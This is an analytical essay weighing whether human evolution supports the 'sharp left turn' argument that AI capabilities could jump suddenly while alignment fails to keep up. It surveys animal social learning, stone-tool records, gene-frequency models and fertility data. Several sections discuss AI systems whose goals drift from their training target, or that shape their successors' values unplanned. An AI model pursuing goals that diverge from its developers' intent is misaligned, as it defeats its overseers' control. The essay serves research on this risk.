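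Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, less than outsiders had tended to estimate. This weakens one of Pope's supporting arguments, which relied on each new model using several times more computation than the last. If a company trained ten models in a row with the same amount of computation, the first nine together would have used nine times as much as the tenth, so there would be more to gain from reusing their training. But a factor of nine is tiny compared with the factor in the human case, and developers already get part of that gain by training new models on the outputs of old ones.

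Kaplan also explains that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks and are rewarded for success. This stage may be the best example of a reserve in AI. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives their capability scores as 127 and 149 and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Much of what o3 needed was apparently already present in a network like GPT-4o's, and further training made it usable. However, the effect on the pace of progress was modest. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), nostalgebraist estimates that progress sped up about twofold, first at OpenAI in 2024 and then at Anthropic in late 2025.

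The speed-up was also uneven across tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an acceleration on three of four measures around the time these "reasoning" models appeared. The exception was a coding test that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on such conditions. This pattern gives some support to Pope's expectation that abilities grow mainly in the areas where training data grow.

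Pope's route through automated research may have begun. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's progress on a benchmark index had sped up 1.9-fold since October 2025, and that AI probably drove much of the speedup. However, EconoTimes, in *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), reports that METR found no decisive evidence of the cause. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. nostalgebraist suspects that the speedup came simply from large-scale reinforcement learning, from which OpenAI had benefited a year earlier.

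The data show faster progress but no reserve of the kind Pope denied. They also show the release of some smaller reserves: two years of delayed research at OpenAI, and abilities that reinforcement learning brought out of existing networks. OpenAI's pretraining loss broke sharply, but Techkoll reports that neither Epoch AI's index of general capability nor METR's shows a break at that time. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long outputs to work through a problem, which affects those indexes but not pretraining loss.

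The published figures don't measure one possible source of further gains. A model can learn a good deal within a single conversation, from worked examples or its own mistakes, but it usually loses this when the conversation ends. This is the closest thing in current AI to learning that is lost when the learner dies. We can't tell from pretraining loss how much models learn this way, or what would happen if they could keep it.

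The suddenness claim needs only progress too fast for gradual correction, not a 100,000-fold leap. By gw's reconstruction, the much stronger GPT-6.2 Astra came only five or six months after the model that first used OpenAI's stored-up research. Pachocki thinks a similar rush of advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries. AI's contribution would make this one of the routes to fast progress that Pope accepted.

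## Whether culture is the right explanation, and what follows if it is

Pope argues that humans took off because they could pass on what they had learned, and that a leap with this cause is not evidence about AI. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, disputes the first claim and describes Pope's version of evolutionary history as something between "speculative" and "wrong". Zvi Mowshowitz mainly disputes the second.

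### Channels that animals already had

In Pope's account, what an ordinary animal learns dies with it. Kulveit objects that animals have many ways of passing something on. Parents teach their young or let them watch. Conditions in the womb and hormonal signals prepare offspring for the environment they are about to enter. Epigenetic inheritance, in which parents pass on changes to how genes are switched on and off, can do the same. Beavers leave their young a dam. Since evolution had already produced so many ways to pass on more than genes alone can, Kulveit thinks it would be surprising if doing more of this still offered an enormous gain.

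His main example is mirror neurons, brain cells that fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another animal perform it. About 10 percent of the neurons in two regions of the monkey cortex do this. Kulveit sees them as a high-capacity channel for imitation, through which a young monkey could copy its mother's skills by watching her.

Researchers disagree about how much mirror neurons have to do with imitation. *The functions of imitative behaviour in humans* describes a "heated debate" of more than 20 years about where imitation comes from and how brains produce it, but also reports wide agreement that mirror neurons are suited to matching a seen action to a performed one. Monkeys have these neurons but long seemed to imitate very little, which is awkward for Kulveit and led researchers to attribute other functions to the neurons. *Spontaneous Emergence, Imitation and Spread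 of Alternative Foraging Techniques among Groups of* Vervet Monkeys suggests that researchers may have done so prematurely, because evidence of imitation in primates has since grown. Even so, a count of neurons doesn't measure how much skill passes from mother to offspring. A monkey may also copy a movement without knowing why it works, which makes the movement hard to improve.

Pope answers that the animal channels are roughly full. A full channel gives every generation the same head start, so it raises the level of ability but not the rate of progress. Suppose again that selection adds 1 unit of skill per generation, but that parents can hand down at most 1,000 units. The species gains those 1,000 units only once, so after a hundred generations it has gained 1,100 units. If it had gained another 1,000 every generation, the total would be 100,100. On this view, many animals have a channel,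 but only humans have one whose contents could keep growing.

Kulveit doubts that the channels are full. He thinks mirror neurons could supply as much as a monkey's brain can learn, and that monkeys probably don't transmit more because the disadvantages would outweigh the benefits. For example, a young animal that spends an extra year watching its mother might start breeding a year later. If Kulveit is right, something must have changed the disadvantages or benefits for the ancestors of humans, and that change explains the leap.

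### Culture as a second search

Kulveit suggests that the change may have been the start of cultural evolution. People copy habits, words and techniques from one another, alter some and abandon others, so that the useful or catchy ones spread. This is a second search, which runs in many brains at once, outlives all of them and moves faster than genetic selection. According to Kulveit, it found several large sources of advantage, including fire, symbolic language and trade between specialists.

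He describes the beginning of this process as the moment when cultural replicators crossed "R>1". *R* is the average number of people who pick up a tradition from each person who has it. If *R* is 0.9, a tradition that starts with one person reaches ten people on average and dies out. If *R* is 1.1, each round of copying has 10 percent more new carriers than the last, and the fiftieth has about 107 times as many as the first. A slight, gradual improvement in the brain's ability to copy could therefore have caused an abrupt change, after which traditions that would once have faded spread and built up.

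Pope thinks of culture as more and better training data. Kulveit compares it to new software, and gives the example of telephone wires, which could always carry far more information than voice calls used, and did once people attached a modem at each end. In the same way, symbolic language might have made sudden use of channels that had existed for millions of years.

Kulveit's most extreme illustration is a fantasy world in which a human ancestor who repeats a particular string of 128 bits exactly can cast a spell that raises fitness by 50 percent. The string is only as long as 16 typed characters, so any animal that can imitate sounds could pass it on. But the ancestors don't know the string, and getting 127 bits right gives no benefit. Once someone discovers it, if children learn the spell from their parents, it can spread from one person in 10,000 to half the population in about 23 generations,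 or less than 500 years. A process that depends on such a discovery is much more prone to sudden jumps than one that depends on gradually widening the channel through which information is passed on.

Kulveit says only that nobody knows enough to rule out the possibility that human history worked like this. Modern humans are unusually good at absorbing knowledge from others, but he argues that this is weak evidence about what started the leap. Genes have had some ten thousand generations to adapt to life with culture, so the ability may be a result of the leap rather than its cause. Similarly, chihuahuas differ greatly from wolves, but nobody would explain their history by saying that their ancestors had a hidden capacity for loyalty and harmlessness.

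### Bees, chimpanzees and puzzle boxes

If poor transmission held other animals back, they should rarely be able to learn from each other what they cannot work out alone. Two experiments from 2024 tested whether they can.

Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024), in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, hid sugar solution under the lid of a small box. A bee had to push a blue tab before it could push a red one, which turned the lid and exposed the sugar. Three colonies had access to closed boxes for three hours a day, two of them for 12 days and one for 24, and no bee opened a box. Training each demonstrator took about two days, and the researchers had to put a temporary reward under the blue tab before the bees would touch it. The researchers then let 15 untrained bees forage alongside a demonstrator for up to 13.3 hours. Five of them learned to open the box,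 although they had never received a reward for pushing the blue tab.

All five bees that learned the task had followed demonstrators that squeezed past both tabs in one continuous movement. None of the five bees whose demonstrators made two separate pushes learned it. Bridges and colleagues suggest that the squeeze brought the first push close enough to the reward for the follower to associate the two, which wouldn't require true imitation. They also can't rule out that one bee in a million might solve the box alone.

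van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, set up a kind of vending machine for each of two groups at a sanctuary in Zambia, 66 chimpanzees in all. To get peanuts, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer and hold it open against a spring, drop the ball in and push the drawer back. In three months none of them managed it. Thieves stole many of the recordings of failed attempts, but a successful chimpanzee would have left a ball inside the machine, and caretakers found none. The researchers then trained one female in each group, over eight sessions of about 20 minutes. In the following two months 14 others learned the skill, each after seeing at least nine successes.

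Chance discoveries can't easily explain this result, because the order in which the chimpanzees learned followed who had watched whom. For each success a chimpanzee had seen, its learning rate rose by at least 46 percent of its rate when learning alone. One that had seen ten successes should therefore have learned at least 5.6 times as fast as one that had seen none. However, most of the chimpanzees never learned, including one called Renate, who watched 406 successes.

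These animals can learn skills from each other that they apparently could not invent, which counts against a version of Pope's story in which only humans have a usable channel. But the channel is unreliable, and neither experiment tested whether the animals would improve on what they had copied. Human trainers introduced the new skill in both experiments, so the most obvious thing these species lacked was a bee or a chimpanzee to invent it. Van Leeuwen and colleagues think social transmission is unlikely to be the bottleneck that prevents other species from accumulating culture as humans do, though they allow that chimpanzees may rely on it less than humans do.

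The bees also fit Pope's account closely. In temperate regions a bumblebee colony normally lasts for one generation. Only young queens outlive the colony, and they may have had little chance to learn from experienced foragers. Bridges and colleagues point out that this would effectively reset any progress every year, however well the workers learned from each other.

### Three million years of stone tools

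Stone tools can help date the start of cultural accumulation, because a tool that needs many steps is hard to invent in one lifetime. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, counted the steps in toolmaking sequences from the past 3.3 million years. They studied 62 sequences from 57 sites, according to ScienceAlert's *A critical boom in technology traced back more than half a million years*. To estimate what toolmakers could achieve without accumulated culture, they looked at other primates' tools, inexperienced people's efforts and stones flaked at random.

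These comparisons gave a range of one to six steps, according to Arizona State University's *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024). Until about 1.8 million years ago, the ancient sequences had two to four steps, which is within that range. From then until about 600,000 years ago they had four to seven, at most one step above it. After that they had five to 18. Paige and Perreault conclude that the ancestors of humans depended on cumulative culture by about 600,000 years ago, some 300,000 years before *Homo sapiens* appeared.

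This timing casts doubt on Pope's figures. At 20 years per generation, 600,000 years is 30,000 generations, in which the longest sequences grew from seven steps to 18, or one more step every 2,700 generations. Over the previous 1.2 million years they had grown from four steps to seven, or one more every 20,000 generations. So the pace increased about sevenfold, whereas Pope expects culture to speed up the growth of abilities by several orders of magnitude. The comparison is very rough because an extra step is not a fixed amount of ability, the longest sequences may have appeared well before the end of the period, and people were learning much that left no trace in stone. But cumulative culture evidently existed for a very long time before anyone farmed or built a city.

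It also counts against a single magic string. If one discovery had made all the others possible, they should have followed within a few thousand years. Dates this far back are too imprecise to exclude a quick jump in toolmaking 600,000 years ago, but such a jump would not explain why farming and science arose so much later. A series of discoveries fits better, with fire, language and other inventions each making further ones possible. Controlled fires, hearths and tools with handles all appear in the Middle Pleistocene, the period that includes this rise in complexity.

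More recent work dates the start of toolmaking earlier but doesn't change this picture much. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* estimates that deliberate flaking began about 3.89 million years ago, and infers that even the earliest hominins (the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives) used tools about as well as chimpanzees do. *A continuous record of early human stone tool production* (Key, Williams and colleagues, 2025) looked for gaps in the dates of African sites from the Oldowan, the earliest widespread toolmaking tradition, and found none long enough to suggest that toolmakers had lost the skill. If parents really did hand it down without a break, the channel for passing on skills stayed open for a very long time while the skills hardly improved. That favours either Kulveit's doubts or Pope's idea that the channel was already full. The evidence is indirect,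 though, because Oldowan tools are simple enough for individuals to have reinvented them, and repeated reinvention would leave no gaps either.

### Culture that does not run into a limit

Morgan and Feldman (2024) conclude in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative* that neither accumulation nor accurate copying is unique to humans. They compared human culture with animal cultures, epigenetic inheritance and parents' effects on their offspring. Many scientists had long held that only human culture accumulates. Arizona State University's *What makes human culture unique?* (2024) gives the example of leafcutter ants. A new queen takes a mouthful of her mother's fungus to start her own colony, and ants have done this for so many millions of years that their fungus now differs genetically from its wild relatives.

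Morgan and Feldman instead consider human culture special because it is open-ended. Other systems of inheritance accumulate changes until they reach some limit, but human culture has no comparable limit. They suggest that this is because of how humans think. To make breakfast for his sons, for example, Morgan has to get the equipment, cook the food and serve it, and each of these goals has its own steps. Other animals may struggle to imagine long sequences or goals within goals. Ten known actions can be combined into 1,000 sequences of three steps, or a billion billion sequences of 18 steps. If an animal can plan only three steps ahead, its culture will eventually find the useful sequences.

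Derex (2022), in *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena*, instead attributes the open-endedness of human culture to people learning to exploit new effects, such as the heat of a fire or the pressure of steam. People can also improve a technique that exploits a familiar effect, as when they refine the shape of a bow, but each new effect creates a new set of techniques to improve. This resembles Kulveit's picture of a search that keeps finding new sources of advantage.

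Both proposals support part of Pope's answer to Kulveit, because animal traditions do seem to stop developing. *The transition from animal to human culture* also calls animal culture widespread, ancient and a dead end. But the proposals weaken Pope's explanation of what changed. If accurate copying and accumulation are common in nature, the larger volume of learning that humans transmit is an effect of the change, and the explanation has to include whatever allowed humans to keep finding things worth transmitting.

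They also help explain why evolution could have left such a large gain untouched. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* describes mathematical work by Denton and colleagues suggesting that several separate barriers stand in the way of cultural accumulation. One plausible barrier is that the long childhood and large brain that help an animal learn culture have drawbacks, and they bring little benefit when its neighbours know almost nothing. Natural selection favours changes that help immediately, so a large gain can remain out of reach if the first steps towards it reduce fitness.

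The consequences for AI depend on which explanation is right. If humans mainly needed to transmit more learning, Pope's reply is strong, since developers already preserve what their systems learn. If humans needed a new way of thinking, their case is closer to Soares's description of general intelligence as something "humans have and chimps don't", and that ability showed its effects through culture. AI systems may have already acquired this ability by learning from human language, in which case the human leap gives no reason to expect another. But they might still lack something else of similar importance. If the crucial event was the start of a second search, the AI counterpart might be a large population of systems that copy and improve each other's methods. Kulveit doesn't know what the AI equivalent of culture would be, but thinks any such process would make discontinuity more likely,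 because human culture produced several great advantages in quick succession.

### How close a parallel has to be

Mowshowitz argues that even if Pope is right about culture, Pope's conclusion depends too much on the details. Pope's list of what a developer would have to do to repeat the human leap begins with deliberately building a fast learner inside the system. Mowshowitz replies that the learner would be just as dangerous if it arose by accident. He adds that it would need only enough extra optimization to be better at whatever matters, not billions of times more than the process that built it, and that failed supervision would have the same result as no supervision.

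He adds that natural selection does correct culture to some extent. For example, monastic movements could grow only to a limited size because their members had no children. But this kind of correction takes generations, and Mowshowitz thinks it worked much better when culture changed slowly. If so, what matters is how much faster the inner process moves than the process that corrects it, and a ratio far below a billion might be enough.

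Pope responds that the list covers only leaps with the same cause as the human one. He never meant that misalignment requires all three conditions. Mowshowitz concedes that he partly missed this distinction, but still doesn't see why the human case should be informative only about cases that match it so closely.

They also disagree about AI systems that take over AI research or look for their own training data. Mowshowitz compares the research to humans working out how to train other humans, and the search for data to parents and teachers creating lessons for children. Pope credits these same human activities with making human progress so fast. Mowshowitz would also expect the resulting gains to be general, because humans repeatedly used one new ability to overcome the obstacle to the next.

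Mowshowitz lists the lengths of earlier periods to show how abrupt this could be. Primates took tens of millions of years, *Homo sapiens* hundreds of thousands, cultural transmission tens of thousands, agriculture millennia, industry centuries and the information age decades. Going from the first AI contributions to vast superintelligence in a few years would continue the pattern, and he considers that sharp enough. The list is weaker evidence than it looks, because people divide recent history more finely than the distant past, so almost any list of milestones that ends in the present will show shrinking intervals. The entry for cultural transmission is also hard to reconcile with Paige and Perreault's date of 600,000 years ago.

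Pope grants that automated research is slightly similar to culture and that data gathering is moderately similar, but he denies that similarity is the right measure. He recommends modelling the causes in each process and applying lessons from the human case only to the causes they share. One shared cause is that more optimization produces more progress. In human evolution, this produced a leap because culture suddenly increased the amount of effective optimization by something like a billion times. In AI development, it only gives reason to expect that larger training runs will continue to produce better systems. Pope also argues that fast progress would not be a sharp left turn unless existing alignment broke as well.

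This is a good rule when the models are reliable, but it helps little when the model of human evolution is in dispute. Mowshowitz says people discuss evolution because they would not have found the underlying mechanisms obvious without seeing the result. He agrees that if those mechanisms made the leap overwhelmingly likely, discussing them directly would be better.

### What one leap can prove

Mowshowitz's most general objection is that a sharp left turn in AI would have seemed less likely if civilization had taken millions of years to reach its present state, with small and steady gains, and people had consciously devoted themselves to spreading their genes. If that history would have counted against the prediction, he argues, what actually happened must count in its favour. Pope answers that such a world is practically impossible. So much learning was being lost that a leap was almost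 certain once culture could preserve it, whether or not general factors cause leaps in other kinds of optimization.

The principle behind Mowshowitz's objection is correct, but it doesn't settle how much the human leap should change anyone's mind. That depends on how likely the leap would have been without any general factors. An illustrative calculation makes the disagreement easier to see. Assume that if general factors exist, the human leap was certain. Let *q* be the credence that culture alone made it certain anyway. If neither culture nor general factors were sufficient, let the chance of a leap be 0.05. The probability of the leap without general factors is then *q* + 0.05(1 − *q*), and the likelihood ratio in favour of general factors is

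1 / (*q* + 0.05(1 − *q*))

To update on the leap, a person multiplies the prior odds of general factors by this ratio. Someone who starts at 20 percent has odds of 1 to 4. The results for three values of *q* are:

| Credence *q* that culture made the leap certain | Likelihood ratio | A prior of 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 32% |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 63% |

Pope's position corresponds to a *q* close to 1, where the leap is almost no evidence. If *q* is 0.9, a slow history would have cut the 20 percent to zero, because general factors would have guaranteed a leap, while the actual history raises it by less than two points. Mowshowitz can therefore be right that a slow history would have mattered a great deal, even if Pope is right that the fast one is barely informative. The slow history would have changed the estimate much more because it was so unlikely in the first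 place.

The biological evidence doesn't support either extreme. Animal traditions and hundreds of thousands of years of slowly improving stone tools are evidence against the claim that passing on learning was enough to guarantee a leap, so *q* should be well below 0.9 for anyone who accepts only Pope's original mechanism. Open-ended culture is a better candidate, and might have made the leap inevitable once it began. But if open-endedness came from a change in how brains work, culture wasn't the only cause of the leap. A value around 0.5 seems reasonable, and at that value the human leap is modest evidence for general factors.

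The 0.05 is also open to dispute, and it matters most when *q* is low. It covers the possibility that humans had a lucky accident, as in Kulveit's story of the spell. An accident that is very unlikely in any one lineage may still be likely to happen in at least one of many. If each of three million lineages had an independent chance of one in a million, the chance of at least one leap would be 95 percent, and anyone discussing the leap would belong to a lineage that had made it. Raising the 0.05 to 0.5 reduces the likelihood ratio at a *q* of 0.1 from 6.9 to 1.8, so the 20 percent rises to 31 percent instead of 63. The many species that never leapt also count against general factors, unless those factors operate only above a level of intelligence that no other species has reached.

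The percentages in the table are credences that general factors exist. Such factors might still have no effect on AI training, for example because developers correct their systems more often or because the conditions for a leap never arise. If they have a one-half chance of producing a leap in AI, the three results fall to 11, 16 and 32 percent, compared with 10 percent before considering the human case. One half is as arbitrary as the other inputs, and we can't get a better figure from human history. Kulveit, who, like Pope, distrusts strong conclusions from evolution, thinks our ignorance about what happened to humans mostly carries over to what we should expect from AI.

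## Whether humans have departed from what natural selection favours

The human leap, whatever its cause, supports the generalization gap claim only if people came to serve their genetic fitness less well than their growing abilities allowed. People who agree on nearly all the biological facts still disagree about whether this happened, because some look at what individuals want and others look at how many humans there are.

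### Offers that people refuse

In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares imagines a stranger who offers to replace a person's enjoyment of scenery and art with a module that better serves the purposes for which the enjoyment evolved, such as leading the person to settle in safe places with plenty of food. If the loss would put off potential mates, the stranger would make the person more attractive by exactly enough to compensate. Someone who cared only about genetic fitness would accept, but Soares would not. In a harsher version, the person dies and something else uses the person's atoms to spread their genes as effectively as possible. For a pure fitness maximizer, this would be close to the best offer imaginable.

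Refusing such offers is weak evidence by itself. People who let strangers alter their brains would probably leave few descendants, so even a fitness maximizer might be wise to refuse. But it is ordinary science that people regularly trade fitness for other things. A commenter on the post points out that Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, pioneers of evolutionary psychology in the late 1980s, rejected the idea that animals pursue fitness itself. They proposed that brains contain many specialized adaptations, each handling one aspect of fitness, such as finding food, choosing mates or caring for kin.

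Soares separates this claim from a stronger one, that the future would not be particularly good if an AI cared about goodness the way people care about fitness. One objection is that people love their children, so an AI with a similarly partial concern for goodness might still do a lot of good. Soares answers that a mismatch between two goals grows as an agent gains the power to pursue its own goal. For example, parents would still love children who had replaced their genomes with silicon, but that love would no longer help pass on the parents' genes.

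We can't infer from human motives alone that humans have departed from what natural selection favours, because the apes did not want to spread their genes either. They were aligned with natural selection only in that their behaviour served their fitness. Showing that alignment fell behind capabilities therefore requires evidence that human behaviour serves fitness less well than it once did, or less well than it now could.

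### Eight billion humans

By the simplest measure, the number of copies of human genes, human behaviour serves fitness better than ever. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (Jacob Cannell, 2023) uses this measure and places humans more than 10,000 times above a typical great ape species. The human population was 8.2 billion in 2024 (United Nations, *World Population Prospects 2024*, 2024), so the ratio holds if a typical great ape species has fewer than 820,000 members. No other living great ape species has that many.

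Cannell argues that only the fitness of the species as a whole counts, because selection works through many variants, most of which fail. On this view, it doesn't matter that people rarely reason about fitness, or that many individuals leave no children. A real failure would be a species that became intelligent, stopped reproducing and died out, and Cannell notes that nobody has found the ruins of one.

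The absence of ruins from other intelligent species proves little. A commenter replies that there would also be none if such species were very rare. Cannell accepts that people could only find themselves in a species that has survived so far. The evidence is therefore a single success, and we could not have observed our own species' failure.

Cannell and the critics also disagree about where failure begins. Cannell counts anything well above extinction as success. Another commenter guesses that even a future that goes well for humans would contain about 1 percent of the gene copies it could have, and calls that a failure. Cannell replies that nobody considers a person with $100 billion a failure at being rich because the maximum is perhaps $100 trillion. This is a fair answer to warnings that AI will kill everyone, since extinction would mean a score of about zero. But the gap claim can be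 true even while the score rises, if the score falls further and further behind what the new abilities make possible.

In the same discussion, Byrnes suggests separating two questions. The first is whether training with a reward can produce a system that does not want that reward. He thinks everyone agrees that it can, and that humans are an example. The second is how likely such a system is to fail catastrophically at what the training rewarded. Byrnes puts Soares's estimate at perhaps 90 percent or more if nobody makes a special effort at alignment, and his own at about 50 percent for the kind of AI he expects. He agrees with Cannell that humans have clearly not failed catastrophically so far, but he doesn't think human evolution resembles AI training closely enough to help estimate this likelihood.

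### A gene that spreads while its species shrinks

Several of Cannell's critics reject the measure itself. Natural selection makes some gene variants more common relative to others, and the total number of copies doesn't directly affect this. The commenter TekhneMakre illustrates the difference with a hypothetical gene. Animals that carry it reproduce slightly more than those that don't, but each copy makes the whole species reproduce slightly less.

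Suppose that carriers have 5 percent more offspring than non-carriers, and that A starts in 1 percent of the species. To keep the calculation simple, assume that each animal has one copy of each gene and passes it to all its offspring (a haploid model). The shared harm affects carriers and non-carriers equally, so it cancels out when we compare them. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.05 each generation:

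ratio after *n* generations = (1/99) × 1.05^*n*

Half the species carries A when the ratio reaches 1, which happens when 1.05^*n* is 99. That takes ln 99 / ln 1.05, or about 94 generations. Suppose also that the harm grows in proportion to A's frequency, up to a 10 percent loss of offspring when every animal has the gene, and that the population would otherwise have stayed constant. After 94 generations, the population has shrunk by about half. Once every animal carries A, it falls by 5.5 percent a generation, because 1.05 × 0.90 is 0.945. If nothing else changes, the species dies out with every animal carrying A. A gene with the opposite effects, which put its carriers at a slight disadvantage but helped every animal, would disappear.

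Something similar happens in nature. In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Sotala borrows a textbook's example of bushes that evolve trunks. The first trees shade their neighbours and take their water and nutrients, so trees spread. Once all the plants are trees, they shade one another, put much of their energy into wood and produce less fruit than the bushes did.

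Cannell replies that selection also acts on larger units, and that organisms have evolved defences against genes that copy themselves at the organism's expense. TekhneMakre answers that by far the most selection is between gene variants within a population, and that people mean this kind of selection when they compare evolution with AI training. He accepts that selection comes closer to favouring a higher total number of copies while a species is still expanding to fill its niche.

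Relative frequency cannot measure the success of humanity as a whole, because the shares of all the variants of a gene always add up to 100 percent. It can only measure the success of individuals and their genes, and most individuals pass up chances to increase their share. As people have gained abilities that apes lacked, such as using sperm banks, the gap between what they could do for their genes and what they actually do has grown. By this measure, the human case is evidence for the generalization gap claim, though by Cannell's measure it is not, at least so far.

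Relative gene frequency is the better parallel, because the gap claim compares what a trained system pursues with what its training rewarded. Cannell's count is more relevant to how much harm a mismatch does. Among humans, one large mismatch has so far coincided with an enormous increase in the number of copies of human genes.

### What birth rates can show

Critics of Cannell also point to falling birth rates. The United Nations estimates that women had an average of 2.25 children in 2024, down from 3.31 in 1990. Its *World Fertility 2024* (2025) reports that the average was around five in the 1960s and that more than two thirds of people now live in countries where it is below 2.1. At about that level, a population with low mortality and no migration eventually stops growing or shrinking. The United Nations expects the world average to reach 2.1 in 2050 and 1.8 in 2100. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde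 and Patrick Norrick have a lower estimate, and conclude in an abstract posted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026) that humanity is probably already below replacement for the first time ever.

These figures are relevant to Cannell's measure, but they don't refute it yet. The United Nations expects the population to grow to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s before it declines. If women then had 1.8 children each and replacement stayed at 2.1, each generation would be about 14 percent smaller than the last. At that rate, the population would take 60 generations, or 1,500 years at 25 years per generation, to shrink by a factor of 10,000.

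Birth rates are an even poorer guide to the relative frequency of genes. A woman with three children increases the share of her genes in a population where the average is 1.5, and reduces it where the average is five. The United Nations finds that people in low-fertility countries tend to have fewer children than they would like, so low birth rates don't simply reflect what people want either. One of Cannell's critics argues that those with the most choice have the fewest children, but Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find that birth rates have fallen mostly outside the rich countries, and mostly among women with less money and schooling.

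Some commenters expect natural selection to correct any departure, because people who want more children will leave more descendants who share that wish. But a variant that strengthened this wish, with the same 5 percent advantage as gene A, would take about 2,350 years to spread from 1 percent of people to half, which is far too slow to keep up with modern culture.

### Existence as the target

Katja Grace (2024), in *Have we really forsaken natural selection*, grants that modern wealth has not led to families of fifty children, but doubts that spreading genes is the right test. She argues that natural selection, in its broadest sense, favours whatever tends to exist, which includes genes but also ideas that stay in the mind, tools that are easy to copy and rocks at the bottoms of mountains. By that standard, humans may be doing extremely well. If they don't destroy themselves first, they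 might spread through the galaxies because of urges that evolved for life in 200,000 BC.

One reply to Grace is that natural selection doesn't favour the survival of a species as a whole, and can favour individuals who are driving their group to extinction. Another is that if the target is only that something persists, almost any process would count as aligned with it. The universe will probably end in a lifeless state that lasts for an extremely long time, so even a process that destroyed all life would lead to something that persists.

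A third reply, which matters more for AI, is that surviving and expanding are useful for nearly any goal, so capable creatures will tend to do both, whatever shaped them. Humanity's survival and spread are therefore poor evidence that it inherited a target from natural selection. Similarly, an AI that survived and spread would not necessarily be doing what its developers wanted. If Grace is right about the target, the human case is no longer evidence for the gap, but it doesn't reassure developers unless they wanted an AI that was good at surviving.

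Byrnes points out, in the discussion of Cannell's post, that the history of life fits many different rewards equally well. Selection might have rewarded copies of genes in physical DNA, copies in DNA or accurate simulations, or copies in anything that works like DNA. If people moved their minds to computers, they would score zero on the first and might score very highly on the others, and nothing in the past determines which is correct. AI developers can say which outcome they intended, but if their training examples fit several outcomes, the system may still learn a different one. Humans illustrate this problem well, even if nobody can say whether they have departed from what selection favours.

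### Fitness as a measurement

Sotala denies that fitness was a target at all, and gives the example of a breeder who has 100 moths and prefers light ones. Each moth has two copies of a colour gene, and 120 of the 200 copies are the light version. The breeder allows 80 moths to reproduce, choosing mostly the lighter ones, and each passes on 100 copies. The light version increases from 120 copies to 5,400, a fitness of 45, and the dark version from 80 to 2,600, a fitness of 32.5. The breeder was selecting for lightness, and the two fitness figures only measure how strong that selection was. In nature, the favoured trait also keeps changing. English moths became darker when factories blackened the cities and lighter again when the pollution cleared.

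On this account, natural selection gave humans many separate desires, including to have sex, have children, protect children and make art, and people still have them all. Sotala also denies that contraception broke an ancient link between sex and offspring, because people have always had ways to limit family size. Among the Ayoreo, foragers in Bolivia, 54 of 141 births during one period of fieldwork ended in infanticide. The Tapirapé of Brazil allowed three children per family. Foragers generally have fewer children than farmers, for whom a child is a future worker. In a 2022 study, 78 percent of people either had children or wanted them. Sotala concludes that the human case is weak evidence that alignment generalizes robustly.

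A commenter replies that the breeder is a misleading example. A breeder can choose either colour for any reason, and the chosen moths then have more offspring. In the wild, dark moths spread because birds overlooked them. Survival and reproduction explain every change of colour, so they are a better candidate for what selection targets than any particular colour. The commenter agrees that people still have their old desires, but says the evolutionary argument requires only that those desires have different consequences in a new environment.

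Sotala accepts that version of the argument but rejects the stronger inference that an AI's behaviour will by default become almost unrecognizable. If the desires themselves were the target, humans have not departed from it, and the human case is no evidence for the gap. But AI developers usually reward a habit because of what it achieves. An AI that keeps the habit after it stops achieving this has failed them, even if its desires haven't changed. Developers therefore have reason to treat the consequences as the target, and on that reading the human case still shows that a gap can open, though not how wide it will be.

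### Two upbringings, two learners

Pope raises another objection, which applies however the dispute over the measure is settled. Each human brain, Pope points out, does its own learning from birth, so a forager of 50,000 years ago and an accountant today are two separate learners of similar design, trained on different data. The evolutionary argument instead treats humans as one system that trained in the ancestral environment and then entered the modern one.

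Pope concludes that comparing ancestral with modern humans provides no evidence about how a trained AI will behave in an unfamiliar situation. The comparison is like one between two networks that were identical and blank before one was trained on chess and the other on poker. How the second network plays poker doesn't show what the chess network would do with a hand of cards. Testing the gap claim would require giving the cards to the chess network.

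This depends on what counts as the trained system. If it is the brain, Pope is right. If it is the genome, natural selection did shape one system in one environment, and that system now builds brains in another. But the genome contains something more like the rules by which a brain learns what to want than a person's finished values. The closest AI parallel is a company using its existing reward method to train a new model on new data. The human case could then be evidence about successive models, but not about a single model after its release.

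Part of Soares's evidence does concern a single learner. A student who first hears about genetic fitness at 20 usually still doesn't care about it. But the student's brain had learned from pleasure, pain and praise, never from fitness itself. The student keeps the values that this learning produced, which is slight evidence that values can survive an increase in understanding.

Mowshowitz replies that Pope's objection should not reassure anyone. If modern people differ from their ancestors because each generation learns afresh, then the goals a system ends up with depend heavily on its data, its training conditions and how capable it is at the time. Developers will keep changing all three as they train more capable systems.

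That is a good reason to doubt that one well-behaved model guarantees another. It isn't yet evidence for the gap, because developers, unlike natural selection, can choose the details, and choosing them well can produce good results. The reply would support the gap claim if greater capabilities tended to make the details worse. The human case suggests one way this could happen. Modern childhoods differ from ancient ones largely because earlier generations used their abilities to build cities, schools and factories, and few of the builders were trying to change what their grandchildren would want. AI systems that produce much of the training data for their successors could likewise change their successors' values without anyone planning it.

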